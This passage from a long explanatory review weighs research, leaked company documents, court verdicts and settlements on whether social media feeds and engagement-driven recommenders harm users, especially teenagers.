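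Most participants didn't comply, however. Of the 467 people who agreed to block mobile internet, 266 set up the block and only 119 kept it active for at least ten of the 14 days. This may reflect weak self-control, but people also need mobile internet for maps, banking and work, and some may have decided the block wasn't worth the trouble.

The main analysis partly addresses this problem by including people whether or not they complied. But it covers only the 313 who completed all three surveys, and those who dropped out had started with worse mental health and attention. Well-being improved by 0.45 among everyone in the analysis and by 0.50 among those who complied. (These figures divide the average change by the spread of individual changes, so they aren't comparable with the standard deviations quoted for other studies.) At most 38% of the people analysed can have complied, so if the benefit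 had come only from keeping the block on for ten days, the overall effect should have been less than half the effect on compliers. Perhaps people who kept it on for a few days got most of the benefit, or perhaps some of the improvement came from something other than the block.

Participants' expectations could explain the improvement. Everyone knew when their phone was blocked, and people who volunteer for such a study probably hope that it will help. Those hopes could affect how they rate their mood and even how hard they try on an attention test. The waiting group also improved when its turn came, which makes an outside event a less likely cause, but that group had the same expectations. A better comparison would give the control group an equally plausible treatment, such as a block on a few apps they rarely use.

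Castelo and colleagues also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three main outcomes. That is only slightly more than the 87.5% expected if each outcome were equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the others.

### Using a product and wishing that nobody had it

A person can also use a platform exactly as planned and still regret that it exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students. They used real payments to find out how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, then asked again for cases in which other students at the same university would deactivate too.

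| Choice offered to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quit, given that the other participating students are asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Have all participating students quit, including oneself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The figures are averages, and 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to quit. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth $0 to a student. Using TikTok is then worth −$24, and being the only one to quit is worth $55 less, or −$79, so the student keeps using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

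A time limit wouldn't help this student, who has no self-control problem and needs other people to leave as well. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy summary of the research, Bursztyn and colleagues report that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished didn't exist. Some mentioned addiction, so the two problems can overlap. When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, the average payment for getting rid of it rose to $43.

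The result is a problem for anyone who treats use as proof of benefit. A platform that looked at the $55 would conclude that it makes students better off. It could even raise that figure by making life worse for non-users, for example by restricting what they can see without an account.

The amounts are uncertain. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to quit for money may like the platforms less than others do. Students also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of going ahead, though those who thought it more likely were more negative about the platform.

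Students might also have used the question about everybody's accounts to express disapproval of technology companies, or of how much time others spend on their phones. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which students wanted to keep. General hostility to phones or technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, but students may disapprove of TikTok in particular.

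### Whether to call it addiction

Courts and regulators have begun to rule on whether platforms are addictive by design, so it matters that different fields define addiction differently. Allcott and colleagues define it as habit formation plus a self-control problem. Clinicians require more. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), lists tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), withdrawal and negative consequences. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, but neither it nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes social media addiction.

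Without an agreed diagnosis, researchers rely on questionnaires, and the results depend heavily on where they set the threshold. In Allcott and colleagues' study, 41% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers associate with more severe addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones. *Hooked on virtual social life* set a cut-off on the total score of a social media addiction scale, which is harder to reach because people can easily have one symptom without the others, and only 5% of its sample reached it.

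Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that many people wrongly believe they are addicted to social media. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), they surveyed 380 American Instagram users and found that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, while only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit, and that news coverage may encourage people to see it as addiction. Over three years, they found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction", compared with 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

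In a second study, of 824 users, Anderson and Wood prompted some people to think of their Instagram use as an addiction. These people felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The label could do harm if it leads people to believe they can't change. But the reported results cover how people felt after the prompt, not whether they went on to use Instagram more.

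The gap between 18% and 2% is strong evidence of a mistake only if people meant "addicted" in the clinical sense. They may have meant only that they keep scrolling longer than they intended. In that sense, 18% isn't obviously too high, given how many people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment chose to limit themselves. Anderson and Wood's results are therefore compatible with widespread self-control problems, and their emphasis on habit fits the lasting effect of the bonus.

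A low average rate of addiction is also compatible with serious harm to a few people. Rincón reports seeing very serious cases of digital addiction in clinical practice, including children who are failing at school, though patients rarely come in complaining of Instagram alone. Surveys and experiments with adults may miss such cases. The average age was 44 in Anderson and Wood's first sample and 34 in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who found similar effects among participants under 30. Those younger participants were still 24 on average, much older than the children at the centre of the policy debate.

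## Audits comparing what feeds show with what users say they want

In an algorithmic audit, researchers outside the company measure what a deployed system shows people, whereas field experiments measure how a feed affects them. The researchers collect the feed that a platform served to someone, build a second feed for comparison, and have people or language models rate the posts in both. If the served feed has more angry posts, the platform amplifies anger relative to that comparison. Because an audit examines feeds at one point in time, it can't show whether they have lasting effects on readers.

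Auditors often compare a ranked feed with a chronological one because this holds constant whom the user follows. If the ranked feed favors the angriest posts from those accounts, the algorithm may be exploiting a reflex, or the user may like those posts best and have no way to tell the platform. Asking users whether they want to see those posts is one way to find out which explanation is right.

### Asking users about each post

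In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter showed 806 American users with what those users said they wanted. The study took place in February 2023, before the site became X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, using an overlay to keep participants from seeing them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility to the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

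| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
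| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

These results hold after correcting for the 26 outcomes the study tested, and labels from a language model gave similar results. Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness and anger, when they saw ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, on the theory that platforms keep whatever brings people back.

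An earlier version of the paper gives some of the results as percentages. Of the political tweets in the chronological timeline, 52% already expressed anger and 38% expressed hostility to the other side. Among the political tweets that the algorithm picked, the figures were 62% and 46%.

The last two rows of the table matter most for the dispute over engagement. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline, yet the audit's participants barely preferred its tweets overall and liked its political tweets less. That is good evidence that the algorithm wasn't simply showing people the political tweets they would have chosen. It is less clear why participants liked those tweets less. They may have disliked the anger, but the ranked timeline also had more political tweets from the other side (16%, against 11% in the chronological one), and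 participants may have disliked those even when they were polite.

The results of reranking the tweets fit the second explanation at least in part. The researchers took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a new timeline from the ten that person most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked timeline. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preference could therefore expose people to more of what they already believe.

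The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of it for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Even with this pool, a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without adding tweets from the reader's own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets in a row is quite different from scrolling past them.

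### Comparing feeds with people's values

People's reactions to single posts might not show what they care about more broadly. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and tolerance. In September and October 2024, they collected the "Following" and "For You" feeds of 715 American X users, chosen to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A language model scored each post for the values it expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. Because this estimate excludes posts from strangers, it isolates how X selects from accounts that people chose to follow.

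X promoted posts that expressed obedience to rules, security in society and tradition. It demoted posts about caring for others, dependability, equality and nature.

A rank correlation can compare how important the 19 values are to a user with how strongly X promotes them. It is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. The posts available from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values for both parties, as people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that X promoted from among those posts had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

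| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X promotes, replication study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values users think X promotes | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A correlation of −0.15 is weak, much closer to no relationship than to a reversal. Both parties overestimated how well X suited their values.

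Epstein and colleagues appear to compare every participant with the same pattern of promotion, estimated across the whole sample. If so, their main result shows that X's ranking tends to favour values that its users rank low. That is a weaker finding than the one 404 Media reported, which was that X learns what each user hates and shows them more of it. The party gap could also arise without X treating Democrats differently, because a single pattern that favours tradition and security will suit whichever group cares more about those values.

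People can also value something without wanting to read about it. A nurse who cares deeply about looking after people may open X for football and jokes. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking users directly what they wanted to see, so their result for political tweets is better evidence of a conflict with users' wishes, though the values study covers a wider range of content.

### Whether angry replies are to blame

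Epstein and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the kinds of engagement X's algorithm relies on. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Since X's formula gave replies far more weight than likes, a Democrat who argued with a post about traditional values could be shown more such posts, and arguing with those could bring still more.

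This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. The data on participants' own behavior cover 961 actions by 149 people, of which 6.8% were replies, or about 65 across both parties. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a summary of the study, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The data don't support this as a general claim, since replies were rare and the positive correlations for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

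Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave a similar account in response to the study. In a post quoted by 404 Media, he said that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. He also said that in the previous month X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier was in a position to know, but he gave no data and had an interest in presenting the problem as solved.

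Li and Gao's reconstruction of X's ranker is a reason for doubt, because changing the weights on replies and quotes hardly altered the order of posts. This result could be consistent with Bier's account if X's change raised only friends' posts. Raising the score of every post likely to draw replies by the same factor leaves their order much the same, but raising only friends' posts moves them above provocative posts from strangers.

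### Users' own choices on YouTube

Both audits of X used the user's followed accounts as a baseline, and a different baseline can give a very different answer. Studies of YouTube reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often arrive at extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos.

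Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithm's role more directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their bots first watched videos that a real person had watched, so that YouTube would treat them like that person. Some bots then continued through the person's actual viewing history, while others used a fixed rule to choose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan material.

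This counts against the idea that YouTube's algorithm leads people to extremes they wouldn't have sought out. It doesn't contradict the results for Twitter, because a recommender can offer milder videos than a committed partisan would pick and still offer angrier ones than a chronological feed would. The platforms also differ, and a video can be partisan without being hostile.

The bots also can't show where the person's choices came from. Somebody who searches for a partisan channel today may have discovered it through a recommendation years ago. People may also have found the accounts they follow that way, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, so both kinds of audit may understate the influence of earlier recommendations.

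### A feed ranked by chosen values

If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, a platform could rank by values instead. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a feed for X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's total is

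$$\text{score} = \sum_{v=1}^{19} w_v \, s_v$$

where $w_v$ is the user's weight for value $v$ and $s_v$ is the post's score on it. This has the same form as X's own formula, with values in place of predicted reactions. If someone gives tolerance a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 5 on tolerance and 2 on wealth gets 5 − 1 = 4. It ranks above a post that scores 3 on tolerance alone.

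The first experiment tested whether people could notice when a feed had been ranked by a value they held. For each of 141 participants, the researchers took about 270 posts from their "For You" feed and made two feeds of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the participant had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants saw the feeds side by side without labels and had to say which contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time. Over four rounds, 37% made no mistakes, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. Everyone recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature, but participants did no better than chance when the value was avoiding upsetting others.

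In a second experiment, 250 participants set the weights themselves using sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that participants recognised their feed 72.6% of the time when they had used one value, but only 61.5% when they had used several. The new order was almost unrelated to X's. On average, about 53% of pairs of posts kept their relative positions, compared with the 50% expected from random shuffling.

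These experiments show that the sliders work roughly as labelled. But participants could recognise a feed without preferring it, and none of them used one for as long as a month. The scoring also gives a post that attacks a value the same 0 as a post unrelated to it, so a user who turns tolerance up will see tolerant posts first but can't push intolerant posts below unrelated ones. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds like this could also create "value echo chambers", a worry much like the one Milli and colleagues had about ranking by stated preference.

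### Serious news and what people click on

People most often say they want one thing and then choose another when the subject is news. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this with Americans aged 18 to 24. In a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half came from reliable or educational sources, and half from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan ones. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from the high-quality sources, but in the mock feed they hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with the low-quality ones.

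Several features of the design may make the gap look larger than it is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had such a gap, so they screened out those who didn't. Of the 38 people screened, 34 passed, but the test was easy to pass. Anyone who reacted to a low-quality post but gave that kind of post no more than one coin counted as having a gap, and ten coins among eight posts is barely more than one each. The coins also forced people to choose, whereas they could react to as many posts as they liked. Someone could like everything in the first feed without contradicting their later preference for science over conspiracy theories.

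The interviews, with 20 of these people, are more useful for understanding how users see the problem. One participant had liked a conspiracy post and then received many more that they didn't want. When participants designed a feed for a fictional young person, they put trustworthy sources at the top, and their rankings resembled an engagement-ordered feed less than random rankings did. Their feeds were as politically mixed as the engagement feed, unlike the stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit. This difference may arise because Milli and colleagues asked people what they themselves wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues had participants choose for somebody else, aloud, on a video call with a researcher. The fictional reader was meant to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. It probably made participants less defensive about their own habits, but it also encouraged them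 to say what a good citizen ought to read.

### How far to trust what people say

Economists have traditionally put more weight on what people do than on what they say, partly because survey answers aren't binding. A person who says in a survey that they want long articles about pensions doesn't have to read any, and may also be giving the answer that sounds respectable.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people get the content they say they would ideally want, in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They trained one recommender to predict which news articles people "actually" wanted to read and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. The first was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal, for example, and the second an article of personal finance tips. The main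 comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two systems made different recommendations.

| Result | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

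Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the lower rows don't reflect only the views of people who wanted to read it. Participants said they enjoyed the "ideal" articles less, which suggests that they weren't giving only respectable answers. But they may have reported feeling "better off" after reading about personal finance because they thought they should. Their willingness to use the service again was also self-reported, and the experiment covered a single article. Both recommenders learned from people's answers to questions, so Khambatta and colleagues were comparing two kinds of stated preference, one of which predicted choices better.

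The Twitter audit also suggests that people's answers reflect their real tastes more than a wish to look good. If participants had mainly wanted to seem fair-minded, they should have rejected posts attacking their opponents. They still accepted those posts and rejected attacks on their own side.

Behaviour also provides some evidence that users' survey answers reflect what they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that ranking partly by these answers can improve retention. If the answers were meaningless, acting on them shouldn't bring people back. But the experts didn't conclude that it always does, and a platform has little reason to keep using a survey that drives users away. Whether a considered wish should outrank an impulse is also a philosophical question that retention can't settle.

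A better test would give people's answers consequences. Researchers could let people set the weights for their real feed and keep those settings in force for several months unless they changed them, which would be easy to do. Allcott and colleagues did something similar for screen time, and most participants still had binding limits on their phones at the end of the study. If people who asked for serious news kept their settings while the engagement feed was one tap away, it would be hard to dismiss their request as mere talk. If they switched back within a week, they might have learned that they didn't want serious news, or they might have given in to the temptation that the settings were meant to control.

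## Company documents, court cases and regulators' findings

Platforms run far more experiments on their users than academics do, but publish few of them. Leaks and lawsuits have made some of this research public. Internal records are good evidence of what staff knew and were trying to do, which outside experiments can't show. They are weaker evidence of how a product affected its users, because a slide may summarise a test on millions of people or only its author's hunch, and the journalists and lawyers who publish slides tend to pick the most damaging ones.

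Verdicts need separate treatment because a jury can decide that a product was a "substantial factor" in someone's illness even if nobody has measured how large a factor it was.

### The 2021 Facebook documents

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and to American regulators. Some of the documents concern a change to the news feed in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to the Journal, the company was also worried that comments, likes and reshares had been falling.

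Facebook's new algorithm scored interactions with points. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare five, and a significant comment 30. Arguments produce a lot of comments, and staff soon reported that the algorithm was rewarding outrage. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts to keep their reach. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm.

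That estimate is one team's account of its own behaviour, and a party has a reason to blame the algorithm for its attacks. But it suggests that the algorithm affects what people post, an effect the field experiments were too small to measure.

The Washington Post reported from the same documents that in 2017 Facebook began counting an "angry" reaction as five likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. Staff found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before.

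This is among the best evidence in the documents, because it records what happened when the company changed its formula. In Li and Gao's simulation of X's ranker, by contrast, new weights for replies and quotes barely changed the order of posts. Perhaps the weight given to angry reactions matters more because these reactions are more concentrated on a particular kind of post than replies are.

The Journal also reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In the most quoted survey finding, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company had good reason to take this seriously, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how those girls would have felt without Instagram.

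### Meta's research on teenage users

Lawsuits have since produced later records. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling against Meta by Judge Bryan Biedscheid, describes several of them:

- Witnesses discussed an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like".
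- "Teen Fundamentals", a presentation from May 2020, drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of the company's own studies. It described teenagers as very vulnerable to novelty and reward because the part of the brain that imposes limits is still developing. A graphic in it ran from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent".
- A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. It also reported that 7.4% used the app at times likely to displace sleep.
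- A presentation from June 2023 stated that predicted engagement had an especially large influence on the ranking of teenagers' feeds.

These records leave little doubt that Meta saw notifications as a way to increase use, and that its researchers thought teenagers were unusually susceptible. It is less clear how well the features work. The graphic seems to conflict with the trial by Dekker and colleagues, in which people who switched off notifications for a week used their phones as much as before. But Meta can measure time on its own apps, across enough users to detect a change far too small to show up in a trial of 205 people. Like estimates of addiction, the 18.3% figure depends on the researchers' threshold for problematic use.

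Other records show whom the recommender leads people to. In a June 2019 test, Meta's staff found that users who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts. Of the accounts Instagram recommended to people the company classed as "groomers", 26% belonged to teenagers. This is strong evidence that the recommender steered adults to children they might not otherwise have found, but not that it gave those adults their interest in children. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with whatever interests them.

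Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified for the state, found that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments. Short experiments make it harder for the company to notice if a feed is wearing people out, and they are also less likely to select for the preference shifts that Russell worries about.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, brought the first lawsuit of this kind to reach a jury. She said that an addiction to social media had worsened her mental health as a child. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against the two remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube.

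The questions the jury had to answer appear in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. The first two asked whether YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation" and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M. harm. The other five concerned warnings:

1. whether YouTube knew, or should have known, that its design or operation was likely to be dangerous to minors
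2. whether it knew, or should have known, that users wouldn't realise this
3. whether it failed to warn them adequately
4. whether a reasonable company would have warned them
5. whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor in the harm

The jury answered yes to every question. Jurors did not have to say which feature caused the harm, so the verdict doesn't show whether autoplay mattered more than recommendations, or whether either would have been harmful without the other. They also did not have to separate what YouTube knew from what it should have known. However, they also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed them to recommend punitive damages.

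The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s problems came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and said that she averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. That figure is a good reply to a complaint about infinite scroll, but it does little to answer one about her early childhood, because Shorts launched in 2020, when she was already a teenager, and YouTube also autoplays ordinary videos.

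A difficult childhood makes it especially hard to establish what caused one child's illness. It could make her ill and also lead her to use her phone more, in which case the phone use might be a symptom. It could equally make her more vulnerable to an app that most children use without trouble. Nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram, and the law didn't require the jury to find that social media was the only cause or even the main one.

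In June the trial judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies filed notices of appeal, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The outcome could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

### Product defect or editorial choice

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American internet companies from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore sued over the platforms' design, and the court told jurors to disregard the content she had watched.

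Mike Masnick, a technology writer and fierce critic of Meta, argues that this distinction does not hold. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would get addicted to it. Masnick concludes that the harm comes from the content and that a lawsuit over design is really a lawsuit over how a publisher presents other people's speech. Every forum has to sort its posts somehow, even if only by showing the newest first, so small sites could face the same claims.

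The example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but design may still contribute, just as a slot machine's design matters even though the machine wouldn't hook anyone if it never paid out. To find out what a feature adds, researchers have to remove it while keeping the content the same. A small study described in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* comes close. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations from social media sites, and participants spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on them. However, removing recommendations also changed what people saw.

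Masnick's legal objection is stronger for some features than for others. A recommender chooses which posts to show, much as an editor does, so it is hard to blame the ranking without blaming the posts it ranked highly. But a notification during a maths lesson interrupts the lesson whatever the post is about. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted by Scientific American, thinks courts can separate design from content in this way, and compares it to the difference between a book's contents and its printing. Eric Goldman, another law professor, thinks the distinction is illusory and that plaintiffs will always get around Section 230 if courts accept it. He also expects the companies to argue on appeal that the First Amendment protects their editorial choices.

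### The New Mexico case

New Mexico's case against Meta had two phases. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated a consumer protection law 75,000 times in how it described the safety of its platforms, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In the second phase, Judge Biedscheid decided without a jury whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that more often covers things like pollution.

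On 6 August, the judge ruled that they were. He called Meta's platforms "a cause of and substantial contributing factor to" a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico. He relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert witness who estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Ward based his estimate on a 2023 state survey and a review of the medical literature, and adjusted for other causes recorded in the survey.

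Researchers often calculate such a figure, called an attributable fraction, with the formula

$$\text{fraction} = \frac{p(R-1)}{1+p(R-1)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who are exposed to something, and $R$ is the factor by which exposure multiplies their risk. In the state's survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than other students to have symptoms of depression. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of students use it that much. If social media causes the whole gap ($R$ = 1.36), it accounts for about 15% of cases. If half of the gap exists because depressed teenagers spend more time on their phones ($R$ = 1.18), the figure falls to about 8%. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which figure is right, and adjusting for family background or poverty doesn't remove the problem.

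Ward's estimate also covers social media as a whole. The judge acknowledged that American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube (73%) or TikTok (57%) every day than Instagram (50%) or Facebook (20%), and he did not give a percentage for Meta's share of the harm.

Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge considered their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the studies together with clinical experience and Meta's own records. This is reasonable for a court, which has to decide on the evidence available, but it doesn't resolve the scientific dispute. Experiments have produced mixed results. Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect on depression when adults cut down, while mental health improved in the trial by Castelo and colleagues, possibly because participants expected it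 to.

Masnick's Techdirt article *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority of users. Masnick takes this as a reason to doubt the verdicts. Her point is a better objection to claims about all teenagers than to K.G.M.'s lawsuit, which was about one person who might belong to that small group.

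The judge accepted that teenagers' mental health has many causes, including genes, family and poverty, but these did not affect whether Meta was liable. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, he applied the principle that a defendant must take the victim as he finds him, so Meta was responsible for making things worse even if New Mexico's teenagers were already vulnerable.

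### What the judge ordered and refused

New Mexico asked for $3.7 billion from Meta (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). The judge ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm. He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month and required warnings on the platforms (ABC News, 2026, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*). The order, which lasts five years, also restricts notifications and sexualised conversations between children and Meta's chatbots (KSL, *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*).

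Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day. The adults in Allcott and colleagues' study averaged 153 minutes a day across several apps, so a limit at this level probably affects only heavy users. These include the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spent at least 290 minutes a day there.

Although the judge had found that Meta's engagement features hurt teenagers, he ordered no changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. On recommendations, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The judge reasoned that the whole industry uses all three features, so restricting only Meta's would damage the company while its competitors carried on using them. Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for the new safeguards.

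### The settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, shortly after a trial brought by four states began in a federal court in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the guaranteed part at $12 billion. The agreement does not end lawsuits by individuals and school districts, and it still needed the court's approval when the parties announced it.

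For teenagers, Meta agreed to set a hard cap on daily time, send no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, limit access at night, and hide like counts by default. It will also offer them a chronological feed without personalisation. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, but the public is unlikely to see the audits.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing when it agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, so the settlement is poor evidence that its platforms caused harm. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts told the Associated Press that such a sum was unlikely or even impossible. Even so, a company might sensibly pay $17 billion to avoid a small risk of losing far more.

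About $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and making comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also tighten its daily cap and block access for more of the night. This condition gives Meta some protection against losing teenagers to less restricted rivals, which partly addresses the problem that troubled the New Mexico judge. Restrictions on everyone could also weaken the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described, since a teenager misses less at midnight if their friends are locked out too.

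Infinite scroll will continue under the agreement. Béjar, who testified at the Oakland trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement addresses very significant problems but does not solve them.

### The European Commission's preliminary findings

European regulators have gone further in asking for changes to the feed itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take adequate steps to reduce them. The European Commission can therefore find a breach without showing that Instagram made any particular person ill.

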